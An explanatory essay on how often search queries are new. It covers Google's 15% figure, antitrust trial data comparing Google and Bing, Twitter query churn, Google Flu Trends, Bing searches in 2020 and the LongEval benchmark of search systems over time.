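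Follow-up questions in AI Mode make it harder to decide what counts as a new query. Suppose a user asks how to prune roses and then types "and in autumn?". Those exact words are probably already in the record from conversations about other topics, but they may well be new when combined with the question before them. An analyst has to decide whether to count the last line or the whole conversation as the query. Counting the whole conversation would make nearly every follow-up new.

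### Why "never" is hard to check

Showing that a query is new requires a record of every earlier query, and Google had already said in 2007 that its record was incomplete. If a company has deleted its logs for 1999, it will count a query sent only that year as new when someone sends it again. Its estimate of the share of queries that are new will therefore be too high by an unknown amount.

Some ways of anonymising logs can also make old queries look new. If a company removes only the user's name and network address, an analyst can still match the text of the query. But a rare query can identify a person by itself, for instance when it contains a name and a street. If the company deletes such queries from its old logs, they will look new when someone searches for them again.

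A company could instead delete the logs and keep only a fingerprint of each query, a method AltaVista's researchers used to save memory. The list of fingerprints would show whether a query had occurred before without recording who sent it or when. If the fingerprints were longer than AltaVista's, two different queries would rarely share one. Some privacy risk would remain, because anyone with the list could test whether a particular name and address had ever been searched for. Google has not said whether it keeps such a list.

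Google's systems do use long windows for other purposes. Navboost, a part of its ranking system that learns from users' clicks, uses 13 months of data. A Google executive testified that this meant "quite literally all" of the data from that time, according to a court filing partly reprinted in HackerNoon's *Google's Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*. A 13-month look-back is therefore technically possible, but nothing connects it to the 15% figure.

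### Should the rate have fallen?

Google's record of searches has grown much larger, which should have lowered its novelty rate according to the growth law. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* collects the company's own figures of 1.2 trillion searches a year in 2012, at least 2 trillion in 2016 and more than 5 trillion in March 2025. An outside estimate published the same day was 5.9 trillion.

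If the window has a fixed length, the record was about 4.2 times as large in 2025 as in 2012. Under the growth law from AltaVista's log, which has an exponent of 0.637, the rate of new queries should have changed by a factor of 4.2^(−0.363), or about 0.6, dropping from 15% to about 9%.

If Google compared each query with everything since 1999, the drop should have been larger. Search Engine Land's yearly figures add up to about 2.8 trillion searches by the end of 2012 and at least 24 trillion by the end of 2024, an 8.6-fold increase. With that increase, the same exponent predicts that the share of new searches would have fallen to 7%.

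But AltaVista's exponent may not apply to Google. Under the growth law, the exponent equals the share of distinct queries that occur once, which was 0.76 in the Yahoo log. Google's early statements also allow a very rough estimate. If 25% of queries were new compared with a one-month record in 2007, and 20% were new compared with a 90-day record in 2008, then tripling the record cut the rate by a fifth, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.8. If the 2007 rate was instead 20%, the lower end of Manber's range, the rate did not fall and the exponent would be 1.

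| Exponent | Predicted rate, fixed window | Predicted rate, everything since 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.637 (AltaVista, 1998) | 9% | 7% |
| 0.76 (Yahoo) | 11% | 9% |
| 0.80 (Google's 2007 and 2008 statements) | 11% | 10% |

All six predictions start from 15% in 2012 and end well below it, though the gap is smaller than the 1998 log suggests.

The earlier fall from more than 20% to 15% fits the growth law well. Google reported over a billion searches a day for 2009, or 365 billion a year, and 1.2 trillion for 2012. With AltaVista's exponent, a rate of 23% at the start of 2010 would have fallen to 15% by 2013. Volume then quadrupled, but the rate stayed at 15%. I would not rely much on the earlier fit, since the 2010 figure came mostly from the United States and "over a billion" is only a minimum.

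### What could hold it at 15%

The number of new searches must have grown from about half a billion a day in 2013 to about two billion in 2025. From the table, we would expect only 1.2 to 1.5 billion with a fixed window, which leaves another 500 to 800 million a day to explain.

**New events and names.** Mueller's explanation was that things are always changing. This is certainly part of the reason, because the growth law assumes that people keep drawing on the same stock of queries, whereas new films, products and scandals keep adding to it. Suppose new things contribute a constant part of the rate, and the rest falls as in AltaVista's log. For the total to stay between 14.5% and 15.5%, the falling part could have been at most 2.5 percentage points in 2012. To be the whole explanation, new things would therefore have to account for at least 13 of the 15 points.

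New needs probably don't account for the whole 15%. When Zhang and colleagues matched Bing queries by meaning, about a third of the apparently new ones expressed earlier needs in different words. If the same holds for Google, new needs account for at most 10 of the 15 percentage points. The share that comes from rewording might not fall either, since people could keep finding new wordings for old needs indefinitely, but that is a different explanation from Mueller's.

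The longer a query is, the less likely it is that someone has typed exactly the same one before. Nikola Todorovic, a director of software engineering at Google Search, says in Search Engine Journal's *Google Says A New Wave Of AI Users Is Transforming Search* that queries are becoming more detailed and, on average, longer. Mohan reports that the average AI Mode search is three times as long as a traditional query.

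This would raise the share of new searches, but AI Mode opened in the United States only in 2025, so it cannot explain why the share stayed at 15% for the twelve years before. Since then, its effect may have been too large to fit a steady 15%. Suppose AI Mode accounted for 5% of searches and all of its queries were new. For the total to remain at 15%, only 10.5% of other searches could be new. So either ordinary searches have become less novel, roughly as the growth law predicts, or Google leaves AI Mode out of the count, or the published figure is out of date.

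**New users and languages.** Growth lowers the rate of new searches only when the added searches resemble the old ones. If four countries with different languages each had 1.2 trillion searches a year and a novelty rate of 15%, together they would have 4.8 trillion searches and the rate would still be 15%, because a query in Hindi rarely matches one in Portuguese. If Google had grown entirely by adding countries, we would expect a constant rate.

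The court filing puts Google's yearly queries at about 200 billion in 2010 and 800 billion in 2021. These must be figures for part of the world, presumably the United States, since the worldwide total had already passed 2 trillion in 2016. Volume therefore also seems to have quadrupled within one country. Much of that growth came from phones, whose users search for nearby shops and restaurants more often, and such queries tend to be rarer. That would help keep the share of new queries up when people type the name of the place, but not when they type "best restaurant near me", which is an old string wherever the user is.

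Google could have changed its definition of a new query by shortening the window, using different matching rules or starting to count images. Alternatively, an analyst might save effort by comparing each day's queries with a sample of past ones, as Zhang and colleagues did at Microsoft. If the sample always contains the same number of queries, the total number of searches Google receives does not matter, and the growth law gives no reason for the rate to fall. A constant 15% would then reflect the size of the sample more than the behaviour of users.

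If Google rounds to the nearest whole percent, the true rate can have fallen by at most one percentage point, from 15.5% to 14.5%. Under the growth law, a drop that small requires an exponent of at least 0.95, which is higher than in either log. But Mueller said "around 15%", which may cover rates from 13% to 17%. With an exponent of 0.8, a rate of 17% in 2012 would have fallen to just under 13%.

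Google has long repeated the same round figure for its search volume. *Gen Z emerges as heaviest users of Google Search* (Eva, 2026) reported that the company was still giving 5 trillion searches a year in April 2026. A month later, Mohan wrote that queries were at an all-time high.

I think the figure has most likely stayed at 15% because of a combination of an exponent nearer to 0.8 than to AltaVista's 0.637, a steady supply of new topics and wordings, and generous rounding. A fixed-size sample would also explain it on its own. Google could settle this by publishing the rate for two different windows on the same day.

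### New to Google, or new to Bing?

Google can only check a query against searches on Google. *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case about the contracts that made Google the default search engine in many browsers and on many phones, showed how different another company's record would look. Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the plaintiffs, took a week of Google and Bing queries from February 2020 and sorted the exact phrases by whether users had entered them on Google, Bing or both.

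His slides at the trial hid the numbers from the public, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024), the filing that HackerNoon reprinted, gives them:

| Who received the phrase that week | All devices | Mobile phones |
|---|---|---|
| Google only | 93% | 98.4% |
| Bing only | 4.8% | 1% |
| Both | 2.2% | 0.7% |

The week's queries included 3,708 million distinct phrases. The figure of 3.7 million in some accounts is far too low, since Google received billions of queries that week.

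These are shares of distinct phrases, and they are as easy to misread as AltaVista's 63.7%. In The Capitol Forum's transcript, *USA v Google* (2023), the judge stops Whinston to ask what the percentages represent, then checks that a later one counts "total queries" and not unique phrases. Google's advantage is much smaller when every submission is counted. According to the filing, only about half of all queries that week were for phrases that Google alone received.

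The difference comes from a small number of very popular queries. A Google document cited in the filing divides traffic into thirds. The most popular third comes from 0.1% of distinct queries, and the rarest third comes from 90% of them. So users send the average query in the most popular third about 900 times as often as the average query in the rarest third.

Most phrases unique to Google were too rare to appear on a smaller search engine in the same week. Of the phrases Google received between one and four times, 99.8% did not appear on Bing. Mikhail Parakhin of Microsoft gave an extreme example, testifying that if he started a search engine on his home computer, every query would be rare.

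Google also missed most of Bing's phrases, which the plaintiffs had no reason to stress. Bing received 7% of the phrases, made up of 4.8% that Google did not receive and 2.2% that both received. So 69% of Bing's phrases (4.8/7) did not reach Google that week, although Google handled about nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined.

Whinston's method makes the overlap between Google and Bing look small because it compares exact phrases from a single week. A misspelling counts as a separate phrase, and a phrase that reached Bing a week later counts as Google's alone. The overlap would be larger with a year of data and some normalisation. The plaintiffs wanted to show that Google's volume gave it an advantage, so they had little reason to choose a method that would find more overlap.

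The phrase count also allows a rough check on the 15%. If Google's American traffic grew steadily from 200 billion queries in 2010 to 800 billion in 2021, it received about 13.5 billion a week in early 2020. About 3.5 billion of the week's distinct phrases reached Google. If a phrase counts as new only the first time it is submitted, at most 26% of the week's queries could have been new. For 15% to be new, about 2 billion of the 3.5 billion phrases, or 57%, must never have reached Google before. That is high but possible in a log where most phrases are rare. The check assumes that the filing's volumes and Whinston's phrases cover the same traffic.

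Whinston also compared Google's and Bing's results on popular and rare queries, using Google's own quality scores from July 2020 to September 2021. Both search engines scored much lower on rare queries. He described the differences as far larger than four points, on a scale where Google hopes to gain one point in a year. Bing was close to Google on popular queries and further behind on rare ones.

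In another analysis, he looked at how often users stayed on a page they had clicked instead of coming straight back. They stayed more often after popular queries than after rare ones, even when he compared queries of similar topic and complexity. The scores are not public, and rare queries are not necessarily new. But a new query has no click history, so results for new queries are probably no better than results for rare ones.

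### What the 15% supports

The 15% figure supports the claim that a substantial share of each day's Google searches match nothing in the record Google checks. Google has given values from 15% to 25% over the years, mostly without defining "new". Strict matching against a short window of past searches could well give more than 15%, and looser matching against a complete record perhaps less than 10%. Even so, the figure is enough to show that no list of past queries, however long, can include every query users will send tomorrow.

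Google's statement is too vague for a precise reliability estimate. For the system that answers 95% of seen queries correctly, the minimum overall accuracy is 85.5% if 10% of queries are new, 80.75% if 15% are new, and 71.25% if 25% are new. A developer who uses Google's number should calculate the minimum across this whole range of novelty rates.

The fact that the figure has stayed at 15% since 2013 is weaker evidence than the figure itself. A fixed-size sample or coarse rounding could produce the same steady number, so it does not show that people's curiosity is constant or that AI search has left their queries unchanged. Other companies also can't assume that 15% of their searches are new, because they have different records of past searches. About half of the searches in Whinston's week of data were for phrases that Bing did not receive that week. Some of those phrases may have been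 in Bing's older logs, so his data cannot show what share of searches Bing would have counted as new if Google's users had moved to it.

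## Search during news events: Twitter in 2011, Google Flu Trends and the pandemic of 2020

Google's 15% is the share of searches that don't appear in a long record of past searches. It doesn't measure how quickly popular searches replace one another, which can happen within minutes during a news event. When it does, a search engine that ranks results partly by how often people use each word relies on outdated counts, and a test set made from last week's popular queries may contain few of today's.

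### Three measures of turnover

In *A Study of "Churn" in Tweets and Real-Time Search Queries (Extended Version)*, Twitter researchers Lin and Mishne (2012) measured this turnover in three ways.

*Churn at rank r* is the share of the *r* most frequent queries in one period that have dropped out of the top *r* in the next. The *out-of-vocabulary rate* at rank *r* is the share of the later period's top *r* that nobody sent at all in the earlier period. This second measure is a novelty rate with a very short look-back window, restricted to popular queries and counting each of them once. The paper's written definition would make the two measures identical, but its results only make sense under the definition given here.

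*Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares the shares of all queries, including those below the top *r*:

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) · log₂(*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*))

Here *P*(*i*) is query *i*'s share of submissions in the later period, *Q*(*i*) is its share in the earlier one, and the sum runs over all queries. If each query has the same share in both periods, the divergence is zero.

Suppose that a search engine receives 16 submissions on Monday and 16 on Tuesday:

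| Query | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| youtube | 8 | 4 |
| weather | 4 | 2 |
| news | 2 | 8 |
| prune roses | 2 | 2 |

Monday's top two are "youtube" and "weather", and Tuesday's are "news" and "youtube". One of Monday's two has dropped out, so churn at rank 2 is 50%. The out-of-vocabulary rate is zero, because somebody had already sent "news" on Monday. The divergence is

½ · log₂ 4 + ¼ · log₂ ½ + ⅛ · log₂ ½ + ⅛ · log₂ 1 = 1 − 0.25 − 0.125 + 0 = 0.625 bits.

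The 0.625 bits are the average number of extra digits needed to store each of Tuesday's submissions in the best code for Monday. The code stores each query as a string of zeros and ones, with the shortest strings for the most frequent queries. Monday's code uses one digit for "youtube", two for "weather" and three for each of the others. Tuesday's 16 submissions take 38 digits in that code but 28 in a code designed for Tuesday, a difference of ten digits, or 0.625 per submission.

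If Tuesday's eight searches for "news" had instead been for "earthquake", which nobody searched for on Monday, churn would still be 50%, but the out-of-vocabulary rate would rise to 50% and the divergence would become infinite, because the formula would divide by a share of zero. Lin and Mishne avoid this by *smoothing*, or blending each period's shares with the average of the two periods. The divergence in the example is 1.06 bits if the average gets a fifth of the weight and 0.32 bits if it gets half. The absolute value therefore means little, and Lin and Mishne recommend comparing only values calculated with the same smoothing.

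### Twitter in October 2011

Lin and Mishne counted all searches on Twitter's website during October 2011 and compared each day with the one before. They repeated the count without searches that came from clicks on Trending Topics, a short list of subjects that Twitter displayed prominently. For comparison, they calculated the same measure for the AOL log of 2006.

| Most frequent queries | Churn, all searches | Churn without clicks on trends | Churn at AOL |
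|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 81% | 44% | 11% |
| Top 100 | 82% | 38% | 21% |
| Top 1,000 | 64% | 32% | 37% |
| Top 10,000 | 32% | 27% | 76% |

Twitter's program picked subjects whose use was rising fast, and a click on one of them ran a search for it. These clicks made the subject one of the most frequent queries, and when it dropped off Twitter's list, searches for it fell. On an average day, 641 of the 1,000 most frequent queries left the top 1,000 by the next day, but only 317 did when these clicks were excluded. About half of the churn therefore came from this feature.

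The clicks also explain most of the queries that nobody had sent the day before. These queries made up 26.8% of the top 1,000 with the clicks included and 3.2% without them. For single words, the rates were 7.3% and 0.5%. The rates are lower for words because users can combine old words into a new query. New words are harder for a search engine to handle because it has no record of how often people search for them or which results they click on.

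Removing the clicks does not show exactly what people would have searched for without Trending Topics. Some users who clicked a subject would have typed it anyway, so the feature may have caused less churn than the figures suggest. Others may have seen a subject on the list and typed it later, and those searches are still counted.

The result also depends on the length of the period. From one hour to the next, removing the clicks *raised* churn in the top 10,000 queries from 29% to 53%. Lin and Mishne infer that a typical trending subject lasted longer than an hour, so the clicks kept the same queries on the list from hour to hour and increased churn only from day to day.

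The comparison with AOL is weaker. Lin and Mishne conclude that Twitter's most popular queries changed much faster than those of a general search engine, up to four times as fast even without the clicks. That difference holds for the top 10 but disappears in the top 1,000. In the top 10,000, AOL's churn of 76% is probably mostly due to chance. The AOL file has only about 230,000 submissions a day, so its 10,000th most frequent query can have occurred at most 23 times on an average day and probably occurred far less often. With such small counts, a few submissions can decide whether a query makes the list. An earlier comparison by Teevan, Ramage and Morris found less churn on Twitter than on the web, which Lin and Mishne think may be because it used much less data.

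### Why divergence fell when Steve Jobs died

Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, died on 5 October 2011, and the news reached Twitter around midnight UTC. At its peak, the query "steve jobs" made up 15% of all searches. Lin and Mishne calculated the divergence between the searches in each five-minute period and those in the period before. The divergence dropped sharply below its values for the same hours of the previous day, though one might expect it to rise.

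On an ordinary evening, two successive intervals differ because most queries are rare and each interval contains different ones. When a large share of users search for the same thing, the intervals become more alike. Suppose that a share *s* of submissions is for one query in both intervals. That query adds nothing to the divergence, and the other queries count only in proportion to their share of the traffic:

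total divergence = (1 − *s*) × divergence among the other queries.

With *s* = 0.15, the total is 15% lower. Searches for related queries rose as well, which would lower it further.

An operator who watched only this number would have concluded that searches had become more stable, just when users wanted something very different from an hour earlier. Comparing searches with those at the same time on the previous day would have shown the change. If one search in 10,000 had been for Steve Jobs the day before, the rise to 15% would by itself add about 1.4 bits to the divergence, before smoothing.

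A few hours later, the divergence was again following a pattern close to the previous day's, but about 10% lower because many people were still looking up Jobs. The individual queries about him faded at different speeds and in different ways. Lin and Mishne conclude that a search engine cannot rely on a fixed formula for how fast a query loses popularity, and needs to update its counts at least every five minutes during such an event.

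### Google Flu Trends

In 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used search counts to estimate flu levels. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) presents it as a way to detect epidemics early. In the United States, it estimated the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, defined as a fever with a cough or sore throat. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects this figure from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers. Google's estimate was ready when the week ended, while the CDC publishes its first figure six days later and revises it for at least two or three weeks as late reports arrive.

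To build the model, Google compared the weekly counts of 50 million common queries with the CDC's past figures and kept the 45 that matched best. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues point out in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the CDC's figures supplied only 1,152 data points. With so many queries and so few points, some queries will match by chance. Google's engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, for example, which match the flu figures only because both rise in winter. If other seasonal queries unrelated to flu remained, the model was partly detecting winter rather than flu.

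That would explain why Flu Trends first failed in the spring of 2009, when it missed the first wave of H1N1, a new strain of flu that spread outside the usual season. Google revised the model that year, and it did better on the second wave.

Flu Trends later erred in the other direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. It overestimated the 2011–12 season by more than 50%, and the next winter it gave more than double the CDC's figure. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that it also placed that winter's peak three weeks late.

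Google's explanation was that healthy people were searching too. eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches* quotes a Google engineer, Christian Stefansen, as saying that people in the United States made more flu-related searches in early 2013 than ever before. Heavy news coverage could well have caused the increase. But Lazer and colleagues object that public alarm in one winter cannot explain more than two years of errors, and that the same model had worked during earlier flu scares.

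Lazer and colleagues suspect that changes to the search engine itself contributed to the errors in Google Flu Trends. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, so a user who searched for flu might also see a suggestion to search for treatments. In February 2012, it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" now returned possible diagnoses, which may have led people to search for the difference between a cold and the flu. Lazer and colleagues found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors.

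This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The second change came about six months after the overestimates began, so it cannot have caused the first ones. Google also never published the 45 queries, so outsiders could not check whether the new suggestions had affected them. Still, the explanation resembles what happened on Twitter, where a list of suggested subjects changed what people searched for.

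This was a query-mix shift for the search engine, but it was more like an answer change for the flu model. The model's input was the query mix, and the same number of flu searches now corresponded to less flu.

Correcting such a model requires recent data from another source. Lazer and colleagues found that even three-week-old CDC data estimated current flu levels better than Flu Trends did. Combining the two was most accurate, with a mean absolute error of 0.232 percentage points of doctor visits, compared with 0.311 for the older CDC data alone and 0.486 for Flu Trends alone. In October 2014, The New York Times' *The New Thing in Google Flu Trends Is Traditional Data* reported that Google was adding CDC data to the model. Google stopped publishing estimates in August 2015 without giving a reason.

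Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, think that critics judged the system too harshly because most compared it with the CDC's final figures, which nobody had at the time. They also argue that Google meant it to support official surveys, not replace them. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, likewise describes its models as a complement to such surveys. Even so, the mean squared error of Flu Trends was 33 times that of the CDC's first, incomplete figures in the winter of 2012–13, and 2.5 times outside that winter.

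Kandula and Shaman then corrected each estimate using the previous three weeks of CDC and Flu Trends data. The mean squared error fell by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215, in the four ordinary seasons they tested, and by 89%, from 5.753 to 0.617, in 2012–13. Their tables don't support their claim that the corrected estimates were also more accurate than the CDC's own first figures. The error of 0.301 they use for comparison appears to come from a forecast based on the previous weeks' CDC data. The CDC's first figures had an error of 0.143, though they came out six days later. In 2012–13, the forecast from CDC data alone had an error of 0.431, so adding search data made the estimate worse that winter, even after the correction.

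### The spring of 2020

The pandemic changed searches on many subjects at once. In *Population-Scale Study of Human Needs During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Suh, Horvitz and colleagues (2020) analysed a random sample of 35.7 billion searches on Bing in the United States, from January to the start of August in 2019 and 2020. They sorted the searches into 79 categories by applying keyword rules to the text of the query, the page the user clicked on, or both. For instance, a search counted as an attempt to buy toilet paper only if the user then clicked on a shop.

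Searches also change from winter to spring in an ordinary year, so Suh and colleagues subtracted the change in 2019 from the change in 2020. For each category, they calculated

*C* = log₂(later share / earlier share in 2020) − log₂(later share / earlier share in 2019).

The earlier share for 2020 is the average from 6 January to 23 February. If a category's share normally doubles by spring but grew eightfold in 2020, then *C* = 3 − 1 = 2, so its share reached four times the level expected for that season. The table converts some of the results into multiples of the expected level. The averages cover the four weeks from 16 March.

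| Category | Average | Largest change by August |
|---|---|---|
| Buying toilet paper | 69 times | 128 times |
| Economic stimulus | 52 times | 287 times |
| Unemployment | 29 times | 53 times |
| Health conditions | 8.7 times | 11.7 times |
| Food delivery | 3.6 times | 4.8 times |
| Looking for a job | 36% lower | 47% lower |
| Educational degrees | 45% lower | 53% lower |
| Buying things for weddings | 64% lower | 70% lower |

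Bing's users are only part of the country's population, but the trends for 13 test keywords were mostly very similar on Google, with a median correlation of 0.96. Human judges checked a sample of the searches matched by the rules and found that 97.2% of the labels were correct. But only 9.1% of all searches matched any category, so the study does not show how much the rest changed.

Queries of one kind can multiply and still be a small share of traffic. *Disparate impacts on online information access during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Suh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2022) extended the data to the end of 2020 and reported shares for one category, queries about health conditions, which rose from under 0.25% of all searches to over 3%. Suppose that a search engine answers 75% of these queries correctly and 95% of all others. The health queries would lower its overall accuracy by about 0.05 percentage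 points before the pandemic and 0.6 points at the peak. The developer would hardly notice that drop in an average score, although about one search in 33 was now a health query, and the engine answered a quarter of those incorrectly.

Reweighting an old test set would capture that drop, but it would not update some answers that became outdated during the same months. The CDC changed its recommendation on cloth masks in early April, and a federal supplement to unemployment benefits expired in July.

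The shifts lasted for very different lengths of time. Searches about the stimulus stayed near their peak through July, while searches for food assistance remained above their earlier level and searches for jobs and degrees remained below theirs. In the 2022 study, searches about health conditions remained elevated for the rest of the year, while those about unemployment peaked in the first month, then tapered off. Clicks on state unemployment sites surged again in August, after the supplement expired. Visits to free online learning sites more than tripled in the first four weeks, but by autumn they were below the level expected for the season.

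National averages also hide differences between places. In areas with a higher proportion of Black residents, unemployment queries rose by 3,026% during the first month, compared with 1,365% in otherwise similar areas. Health queries rose by about 200 percentage points less in lower-income areas. A test set reweighted to the national mix of queries would therefore mismeasure how well the search engine served people in these areas.

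None of these studies separates the effect of the virus from that of other events in 2020. Some of the growth came from people doing online what they had done in person, such as buying groceries. The cause makes little difference for a search engine, which has to answer the queries either way.

### Daily cycles, short bursts and lasting changes

Some of these changes repeat every day. Lin and Mishne found strong daily cycles in how much Twitter queries changed from hour to hour, because users in Japan wake up as users in the United States go to bed. The queries in each hour differ from those in the hour before but resemble those from the same hour on other days. A test set that samples every hour of the day covers this kind of change, but a novelty rate calculated over a year does not show it, because the same queries keep coming back.

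A short burst of searches, such as the one after Jobs's death, produces some new queries but barely changes the yearly rate. If a news event raised the share of new queries from 15% to 25% for a whole day, the average for the year would rise by less than 0.03 percentage points. A burst can also lower the rate while it lasts. People had searched for "steve jobs" long before he died, so when that query takes up 15% of the traffic, only the other 85% can contain new queries. If 15% of those are new, the rate across all traffic drops to 12.75%.

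The yearly rate is also a poor measure of lasting changes. Many searches in the spring of 2020 used old words such as "toilet paper" or "unemployment", and even a new query counted as new only at first. When Google confirmed its 15% figure in August 2020, several of Bing's categories were still far from their earlier levels.

Of the three, a lasting change does the most damage to an old test score, because the score stays wrong until somebody corrects it. But it also gives the developer time to reweight the test set and look up the answers again. A burst is usually over before the developer could do this, so they have to rely on live counts and comparisons with the same hour on the previous day.

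## LongEval: testing search systems on queries from later months

The studies of Twitter, flu searches and the pandemic measured how queries changed, but not how much worse a search engine's results became. Measuring that requires running the same system on queries from different months and scoring its results for each month. LongEval, a yearly competition, has done this since 2023 at CLEF (the Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum), where research teams test their systems on shared data.

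### What a test collection contains

A retrieval test collection consists of documents, queries and relevance judgements, which record how well a document answers a query. A system ranks the documents for each query, and a program scores the ranking against the judgements. Since all three parts stay fixed, anyone can compare a new system with an old one without judging the documents again.

But a fixed collection reflects only the time when it was built. By July 2025, a collection built that March has outdated judgements for "who is the pope", lacks many pages about the new pope, and doesn't include the query "kpop demon hunters". New judgements, documents or queries may therefore mean that a score from March no longer holds in July. *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections* (Keller, Breuer and Schaer, 2024) treats these three changes separately, though in practice they usually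 occur together.

LongEval tests the same search system on collections from different months. Participants build the system with data from the earliest months, then run it without retraining on later *snapshots*, each containing one month's documents, queries and judgements. Because the system stays the same, any change in its score comes from changes in the collection.

### Queries and clicks from Qwant

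The web snapshots come from Qwant, a French search engine. The sizes below are from the overviews of the first three editions: *Extended Overview of the CLEF-2023 LongEval Lab* (Alkhalifa, Bilal and colleagues, 2023), *Extended overview of the CLEF 2024 LongEval Lab* (Alkhalifa, Borkakoty and colleagues, 2024), and *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025).

| Edition | Data from | Queries | Documents (millions) |
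|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | June 2022 (training) | 672, plus 98 for testing | 1.57 |
| | July 2022 | 882 | 1.59 |
| | September 2022 | 923 | 1.08 |
| 2024 | January 2023 (training) | 599 | 2.05 |
| | June 2023 | 407 | 1.79 |
| | August 2023 | 1,518 | 2.53 |
| 2025, web | June 2022 to February 2023 (training) | 119,341 | 19 |
| | March to August 2023 | 63,416 | 14 |
| 2025, science | November to December 2024 (training) | 393, plus 99 for testing | about 2 |
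| | January 2025 | 492 | over 1 |

The scientific queries come from CORE, a search engine for open-access research papers. According to LongEval's website, scientific queries can be longer than web queries, and users look further down the list of results. The 2026 edition, LongEval's fourth, focuses on scholarly search, according to CLEF. Yang and Wu took part in that edition, and *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (Yang and Wu, 2026) describes its aim as finding systems that work on the current papers and remain usable as more accumulate.

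The collection has millions of pages, too many to judge by hand, so the organisers infer relevance from clicks. Users click more on the top results whatever their quality, and the organisers correct for this with a *click model*. *DS@GT at LongEval* (2025), a participant's paper, explains that the model assumes users read the results from top to bottom and click only on those that look attractive. If a user skips the first two results and clicks on the third, that counts against the first two. A more detailed model is not possible because Qwant, to protect its users' privacy, does not record how long they stay on a page or how they rephrase a query.

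Clicks yield few relevance judgements. *Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Keller, Breuer and Schaer, 2024) reports an average of 14 judged pages per query in the 2022 data, only one of them highly relevant. A system's score on a query can therefore depend on where it ranks a single page. Clicks also miss good pages that Qwant did not display. When people judged pages by hand for a sample of the 2023 queries, they found more than 100 relevant pages for some queries, far more than the clicks had suggested.

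Most queries in each test set do not appear in the earlier sets. A little over a quarter of the July 2022 queries and about a fifth of the September queries also occur in the June set. (These figures correct for swapped rows and columns in the published table, which otherwise doesn't fit the sizes of the sets.) In the 2024 edition, 32% of the June queries and 17% of the August queries also occur in the January set.

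We can't tell much from these shares about how many of Qwant's queries were new, because each set is a small sample. One team in 2025 also noticed that many queries in the collection differed only in spelling or word order.

The way LongEval selects queries probably leaves out much of the change described in the previous section. *DS@GT at LongEval* reports that the organisers chose topics that were stable over time. They then took queries containing the topic's words from Qwant's log, according to *Evaluating Temporal Persistence Using Replicability Measures* (2023). The test sets include queries such as "potato salad", "taxes" and "used car". A newly released film is unlikely to be chosen as a topic, so LongEval may understate how much changing queries affect a web search engine.

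### Scoring a ranking

LongEval's main measure is *nDCG* (normalised discounted cumulative gain). Each document has a grade, here 0 for not relevant, 1 for relevant and 2 for highly relevant. In the common form of the measure, a document at rank *i* contributes

grade ÷ log₂(*i* + 1),

so the same document counts for less further down the list. The sum over the list, divided by the sum for the best possible order, is the nDCG. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 if the list contains nothing relevant.

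Suppose a system returns three pages for "how to prune roses", with grades 1, 0 and 2, and no other page is relevant. The sum is 1/1 + 0/1.58 + 2/2 = 2. The best order, with grades 2, 1 and 0, gives 2/1 + 1/1.58 = 2.63, so the nDCG is 2/2.63 = 0.76.

A month later, somebody publishes another excellent guide to pruning, and the system returns the same three pages as before. The best possible list now has grades 2, 2 and 1, with a discounted total of 3.76, so the nDCG drops to 0.53. The three pages are as good as they were, but the score is lower because the system missed the new guide.

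LongEval averages nDCG over all queries in a snapshot and compares snapshots by the relative change, (new score − old score) ÷ old score. An average that falls from 0.40 to 0.30 has changed by −25%. The overviews use the opposite sign, so their positive numbers mean a decline, even where Cancellieri and colleagues call it "relative improvement". The 2025 edition mostly uses nDCG@10, which counts only the first ten results.

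### How far scores moved

In the first edition, scores rose by an average of 2% from June to July 2022 and 4% from June to September. These changes are too small to mean much, because the June scores are averages over only 98 queries. If a system got one of those queries completely right instead of completely wrong, its average would rise by 0.01, or about 3%. For two of the 98, the click model had found no relevant page, so every system scored zero on them.

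LongEval supplies the French text and an automatic English translation. The choice between them affected the 2023 results more than the passing months did. The organisers ran two systems of their own on both versions. One was BM25, a standard keyword formula that scores a page by how often it contains the query's words, giving rare words more weight. The other used T5, a neural language model, to reorder the search results.

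| System | Language | June 2022 | July 2022 | September 2022 | Change from June to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | French | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.353 | 0% |
| BM25 | English | 0.269 | 0.287 | 0.299 | +11% |
| T5 | French | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.380 | +1% |
| T5 | English | 0.289 | 0.320 | 0.335 | +16% |

All four rows use the same months, original queries and judgements, but the test became easier only for the translated queries. The translations of the later queries may have been better, or those of the 98 June queries may have been unusually bad.

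In 2024, every system lost ground. The average nDCG fell from 0.318 in June 2023 to 0.238 in August, or by 25%. (Another table in the overview gives averages of 0.305 and 0.228, but the 66 listed June scores average 0.318.)

The 2025 edition covered more months. From March to May 2023, almost half of the systems improved, but by August all but one had fallen below their March score. The table shows the nDCG@10 of three of the best systems and a BM25 baseline:

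| System | March 2023 | May 2023 | August 2023 | Change from March to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team RACOON, best run | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.368 | −33% |
| Baseline that promotes pages with earlier clicks | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.374 | −29% |
| Team RISE | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 | −22% |
| BM25 baseline | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 | −10% |

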